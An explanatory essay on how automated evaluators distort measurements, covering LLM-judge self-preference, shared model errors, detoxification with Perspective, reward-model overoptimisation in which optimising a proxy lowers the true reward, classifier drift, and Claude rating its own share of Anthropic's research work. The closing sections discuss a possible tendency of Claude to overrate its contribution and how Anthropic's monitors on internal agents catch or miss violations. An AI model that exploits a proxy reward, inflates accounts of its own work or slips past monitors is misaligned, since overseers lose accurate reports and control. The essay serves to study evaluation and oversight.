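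The paper makes a good case for testing judges on each task, but it doesn't show that a particular judge fails on a particular task. The July audit includes a result that favours model judges. On the 200 technical answers, the best judge agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.620, while people agreed with each other at 0.562. By this standard, replacing one annotator with the judge would lose nothing. But on PandaLM, people reached 0.920 and the best judge only 0.753. The judge compares best with people where they disagree most, and low human agreement is easier to match. Picking the best of several judges after seeing their scores also makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

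Another advantage of some judges is that their results are repeatable. The high error correlations in the audit mean that a Qwen judge usually fails on the same items when it is run again. This makes its scores easy for other researchers to reproduce, but it also means that rerunning the judge doesn't improve them.

### Another family, a panel or a human check

Choosing a judge from another family removes self-preference and the family effect of about 7 points, which is worth doing when systems have close scores. Awuni and colleagues note that the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of one AlpacaEval ranking was 1.09 points. Changing families does much less to reduce shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Hugging Face data, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. But an average pair of models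 with neither in common still gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions both got wrong, three times the rate expected from random choice. In the earlier comparison of judges on label flips, the independent LLMs were also no closer to people, on average, than the generators were.

A panel with one judge from each family dilutes family preference. With four judges, an extra 3.4 to 8.4 points from one judge adds only 0.9 to 2.1 points to the average, and the competing families get similar help. A system whose family has no judge on the panel gets no such help, so the choice of members can still matter. Awuni and colleagues found that an unbalanced panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced one.

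Mixed panels are less effective against shared mistakes. Those in the July audit were less accurate than they would have been if their members had erred independently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a larger example, though its models answered legal questions instead of judging. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An equal vote also counts weak models the same as strong ones, so a researcher should compare a panel with its best member before paying for the rest.

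Checking a sample against human labels is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require knowing the source of the error. If a judge scores one editor five points too high, the corrections described earlier subtract those points whether they come from self-preference, shared mistakes or a bias toward long sentences. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating each judge-model pair separately on ground truth.

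Chen and colleagues suggest concentrating human review on tasks that the judge itself performs badly. This finds errors efficiently, but the corrections require a random sample. Researchers can still use the reviewed texts if they record each text's chance of selection and give more weight to texts that were less likely to be selected.

The drawback of human labels is that many are needed. With 200 labelled outputs per editor, the earlier example gave 95% margins of 5.2 and 5.9 points, so the margin for the difference between the two editors is about 8 points. That is larger than the average family effect, so the sample would remove the bias on average but often could not show which of two editors with similar performance was better. Halving the margin would take roughly four times as many labelled and machine-scored outputs. For sentiment, labelling is fairly quick, because a reader needs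 only a few seconds to decide whether a review is still negative.

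## Observations of evaluators in use

In most of the studies so far, an evaluator scored outputs that a system had already produced. Developers also use evaluators to shape what a system produces. They filter training data by score, reward a system for high scores during training, or keep the highest-scoring of several outputs. All three methods pass on the evaluator's errors along with its correct labels.

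Suppose an editor turns only 10% of negative reviews positive, and a classifier labels 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures as positive. In 1,000 edits, the classifier accepts 90 successes and 180 failures, so the measured success rate is 27%. A researcher then has the editor retry each review until the classifier accepts the result. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the measured rate rises to 100%, while the true rate rises to 90 out of 270, or 33%. Retrying improves the results but increases the classifier's overestimate from 17 percentage points to 67.

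The classifier's earlier error rates can't correct the 100% success rate it reports on the selected edits. It labels all of these edits positive, whether they succeeded or failed, so its true-positive and false-positive rates on them are both 1. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by the difference between those two rates, which here is zero. The researcher needs human labels or a different evaluator.

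### Detoxification in 2021

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues used classifiers to make a language model less toxic, and found both real improvement and side effects. Their main evaluator was Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that could make people leave a discussion.

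The model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. To filter the training data, the researchers removed documents with a Perspective score above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. To filter outputs, they had the model generate up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping when a separate BERT classifier gave one a very low toxicity score.

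They tested the results on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web. The model continued each one 25 times. The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Outputs filtered | 0.31 | 0.05 |
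| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Human ratings confirmed that the detoxification methods worked. At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per method, and the average human rating mostly fell along with the average Perspective score. But after strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives according to the human ratings. Many of these false positives mentioned identity groups. Of the continuations scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

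A high share of false positives does not by itself show that the model had learned Perspective's errors. Detoxification makes toxic texts rarer, and when a property is rare, a classifier's flags are less often correct even if its error rates stay the same, as with the rarely active features described earlier. The remaining high scores are then mostly classifier mistakes, and reducing them further may not make the model less toxic.

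The evidence that Perspective's errors affected the model is the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on text by or about different groups. Filtering the training data raised the loss for every group, but most for marginalised ones. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), while the filtered models did worse on sentences about female actors. The unfiltered model also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), yet filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, creating a weakness the unfiltered model did not have. The loss was already higher on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

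The same tweets also served as prompts. After filtering, Perspective classified at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of the others. Average human toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. The human ratings do not show the gap found with Perspective, but 100 samples per dialect are too few to rule it out.

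Welbl and colleagues warn that a small change in loss does not prove fairness. Filtering the outputs raised the loss by similar small amounts for all groups, but even a filter that flagged every text about actresses could have little effect on this measure.

### When more optimisation lowers the true score

Welbl and colleagues compared a few fixed methods, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, increased the amount of optimisation gradually. Human ratings at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. The score from one of these smaller models is the proxy reward. The researchers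 optimised a language model's responses for the proxy reward and measured how the gold reward changed.

They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the researcher keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In reinforcement learning, the proxy reward changes the language model itself. The researchers measured the distance from the original model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the optimised system produces every response with its original probability. For best-of-n sampling it is

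$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy model and its training data. The α term gives the early gain, and the β term lowers the reward as d increases. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). The next table shows an example with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

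| Responses generated (n) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 responses is then hardly better than choosing from 4, even though the chosen response has a much higher proxy reward. Gao and colleagues picked the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000.

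Random error in the proxy would not be enough to explain the decline. If the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, a response whose proxy reward is one point above average has a gold reward above average by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points, on average. This is the reliability coefficient from the first section. With a reliability of 0.75, a quarter of any apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward. Because the gold reward fell, either the noise had a different distribution or the proxy had systematic errors. A sentiment classifier that gives too much credit for "wonderful" has a systematic error of this kind. Light optimisation against it might produce warmer reviews, and heavy optimisation might produce strings of praise.

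Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty to training had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

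The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from another model, and people might disagree with both. A mistake that the proxies learned from the large reward model would count as correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward, so it has the same limitation. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so these results don't single out the logarithmic formula.

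### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for the best possible gain. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the largest KL divergence allowed, σ the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and p the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Under their simplified model, the average gain can't exceed

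$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about the others, so choosing one of them is no better than average. Only about 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the highest of m normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Once K is larger than the logarithm in the formula, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may only exploit errors in the proxy.

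Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by using a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and recorded the highest gold reward that each reached with best-of-n sampling, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between √(log M) and log M was significant only for the larger proxies.

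More labels help little under either formula. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's clear preference.

These results are hard to use directly, because Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold reward. A developer sees only the proxy reward, which does not show when the peak has passed, and would need human labels at several levels of optimisation to find it. The experiments also used no human preferences or reinforcement learning. To check the best-of-n results, the researchers gave more weight to high-scoring responses among those already sampled, and got a similar curve.

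### Holding an evaluator back

Researchers often optimise with one evaluator and report the score of another. In the example of the retried edits, classifier A accepted every edit, but only a third were truly positive. Suppose classifier B, which was not used in the selection, also has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. If its errors are independent of A's, it will accept about 43% of the edits (0.33 × 0.90 + 0.67 × 0.20). This is much closer to the true rate than A's 100%, and correcting for B's error rates gives 33%.

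If B also accepts half of A's false positives, the reported rate is 63%. If B accepts all of them, the reported rate is 97% and the safeguard has failed. B's ordinary false-positive rate of 0.20 does not measure this risk, because the selection has filled the test set with failures that A wrongly accepts.

Classifiers trained on the same data can make the same errors. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a BERT classifier so that Perspective would not both filter and evaluate them. But the BERT classifier was trained on CivilComments, a toxicity dataset released by researchers at Jigsaw. It may have shared some of Perspective's errors about identity terms, so the human ratings are a better check on the filter than Perspective's low scores.

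*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes the same problem with Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw published for three competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. A paper that reports both Perspective and Detoxify scores is therefore not reporting two independent measurements.

Some research had no held-out evaluator. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and found that researchers had labeled training data with its scores, trained models on those labels, and then evaluated the models with Perspective. A model that copies Perspective's mistakes does well on such a test. For example, if Perspective wrongly flags "I am a gay man", a model that never writes this sentence gets a better score.

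A held-out evaluator can also lose its independence through repeated use. If a researcher tries 20 versions of an editor and publishes the one with the best held-out score, the researcher has used that evaluator to select the editor, so the final comparison needs a fresh evaluator or human labels. Choosing an evaluator from another developer helps with self-preference, but models from different developers still share many errors, as the previous section showed.

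### Perspective's changing scores

Even an independent evaluator gives comparable scores only if it stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling its users. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts scored as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% decrease (the paper gives 49%). The dataset had been built to include 25,000 texts with scores of at least 0.75, but only 5,228 texts still scored that high.

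The change also altered comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had scored 37 models for toxicity as it added them, so the scores came from different dates. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because a model that moves up pushes others down. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd place when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

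Papers that copied older results had the same problem. The UDDIA paper reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% for its detoxification method, and compared this with results for earlier methods copied from a previous paper. A few months later, Perspective scored the same UDDIA texts at 23.6%. A reader could mistake this drop of almost 10 points for progress. When all the methods were rescored, UDDIA looked worse relative to most of the earlier ones than it had originally.

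Rescoring only part of an experiment creates another mismatch. Researchers report toxicity separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they rescore the continuations with a new version of the classifier but keep the old labels for the prompts, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the new version scores as non-toxic. Models then look less toxic on this group than they do when the new version scores both the prompts and the continuations.

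Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and then close, and that Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another service. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026. Once the service closes, researchers won't be able to use Perspective to score a new system and add it to an old comparison. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which provide a reference point for those texts but not for new ones.

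Replacements can have the same weakness. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. Researchers can keep an open model such as Llama Guard fixed by saving its weights, but it receives the definition of harmful content in a prompt, and changing the prompt can still change the scores.

### What to record

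Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish model outputs, their scores and the date of scoring. Hartmann and colleagues also ask researchers to report the threshold, the version where one exists, and the prompts and settings of LLM judges. The table extends their advice to the other evaluators discussed so far.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the evaluator, or the date of each call if it has no version number | To tell whether two scores come from the same evaluator |
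| Full prompt and sampling settings of an LLM judge, and the order of the responses | To run the same judge again |
| Threshold, and the treatment of ties, refusals and unreadable replies | To turn scores into labels by the same rule |
| Raw score or reply for every text | To apply another threshold or find parsing errors |
| Every source text and output, including any shortening before scoring | To score the same texts with another evaluator |
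| Whether the evaluator also filtered, trained or selected the outputs | To judge whether the score is independent |

The outputs matter most when an evaluation service closes. A later researcher who has only a published rate of 62% can't tell whether a different result comes from a better editor or a more lenient evaluator, but one who has the texts can score both editors with the same current evaluator. Shortening of the input belongs in the table because users may not notice it. Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of each text, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and its published documentation did not mention this.

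Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that maintainers rescore a control set of texts each time they add a system to a benchmark. If those scores change, the maintainers should rescore every earlier system. If the earlier outputs are no longer available, the maintainers should mark the old results as outdated or remove them.

### Claude rates Claude's share of the work

AI developers now use evaluators to report on their own operations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude leading the work, AI completes most of a task from a general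 instruction while a person supervises.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the rating procedure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how the tasks were done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the AL ratings. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

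These figures put at least 64% of the work at AL3, just below the line for "leads". The 26% is therefore sensitive to how the rating model reads a phrase like "close human direction". If it recognised 90% of AL4 work and wrongly raised 10% of the other work to AL4, a true share of 20% would produce the reported 26%:

$$0.20\times0.90+0.80\times0.10=0.26$$

A tendency of Claude to overrate its own contribution would push the figure in the same direction.

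The February result was below 1%, so the rater's false-positive rate on that month's tasks must have been below about 1%. A rater that wrongly classified 10% of tasks as led by Claude would have reported about 10% even if Claude had led none. If Anthropic used the same procedure for both months, a constant error rate can't explain the rise. But the error rate may have grown as more tasks became borderline, so the increase is better supported than the exact figure of 26%.

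Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Employees could check the ratings by classifying a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. The sample would need enough tasks near the line between AL3 and AL4 to measure the errors there.

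Anthropic also uses automated monitors on the roughly 30,000 AI agents that work on its main internal platform at any one time. According to Mint, one monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 decisions. Another checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those transcripts reach a person.

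Reviewing the 50 most urgent cases is a sensible way to find harmful behaviour, but it can't show how much the monitors miss, because people see only transcripts that a monitor has flagged. A small random sample of unflagged transcripts would not help much either. If one in 10,000 contained a serious problem, a sample of 50 would include one only 0.5% of the time. Developers can instead plant known violations and count how many the monitor catches, which gives its true-positive rate for the kinds of violation they planted.
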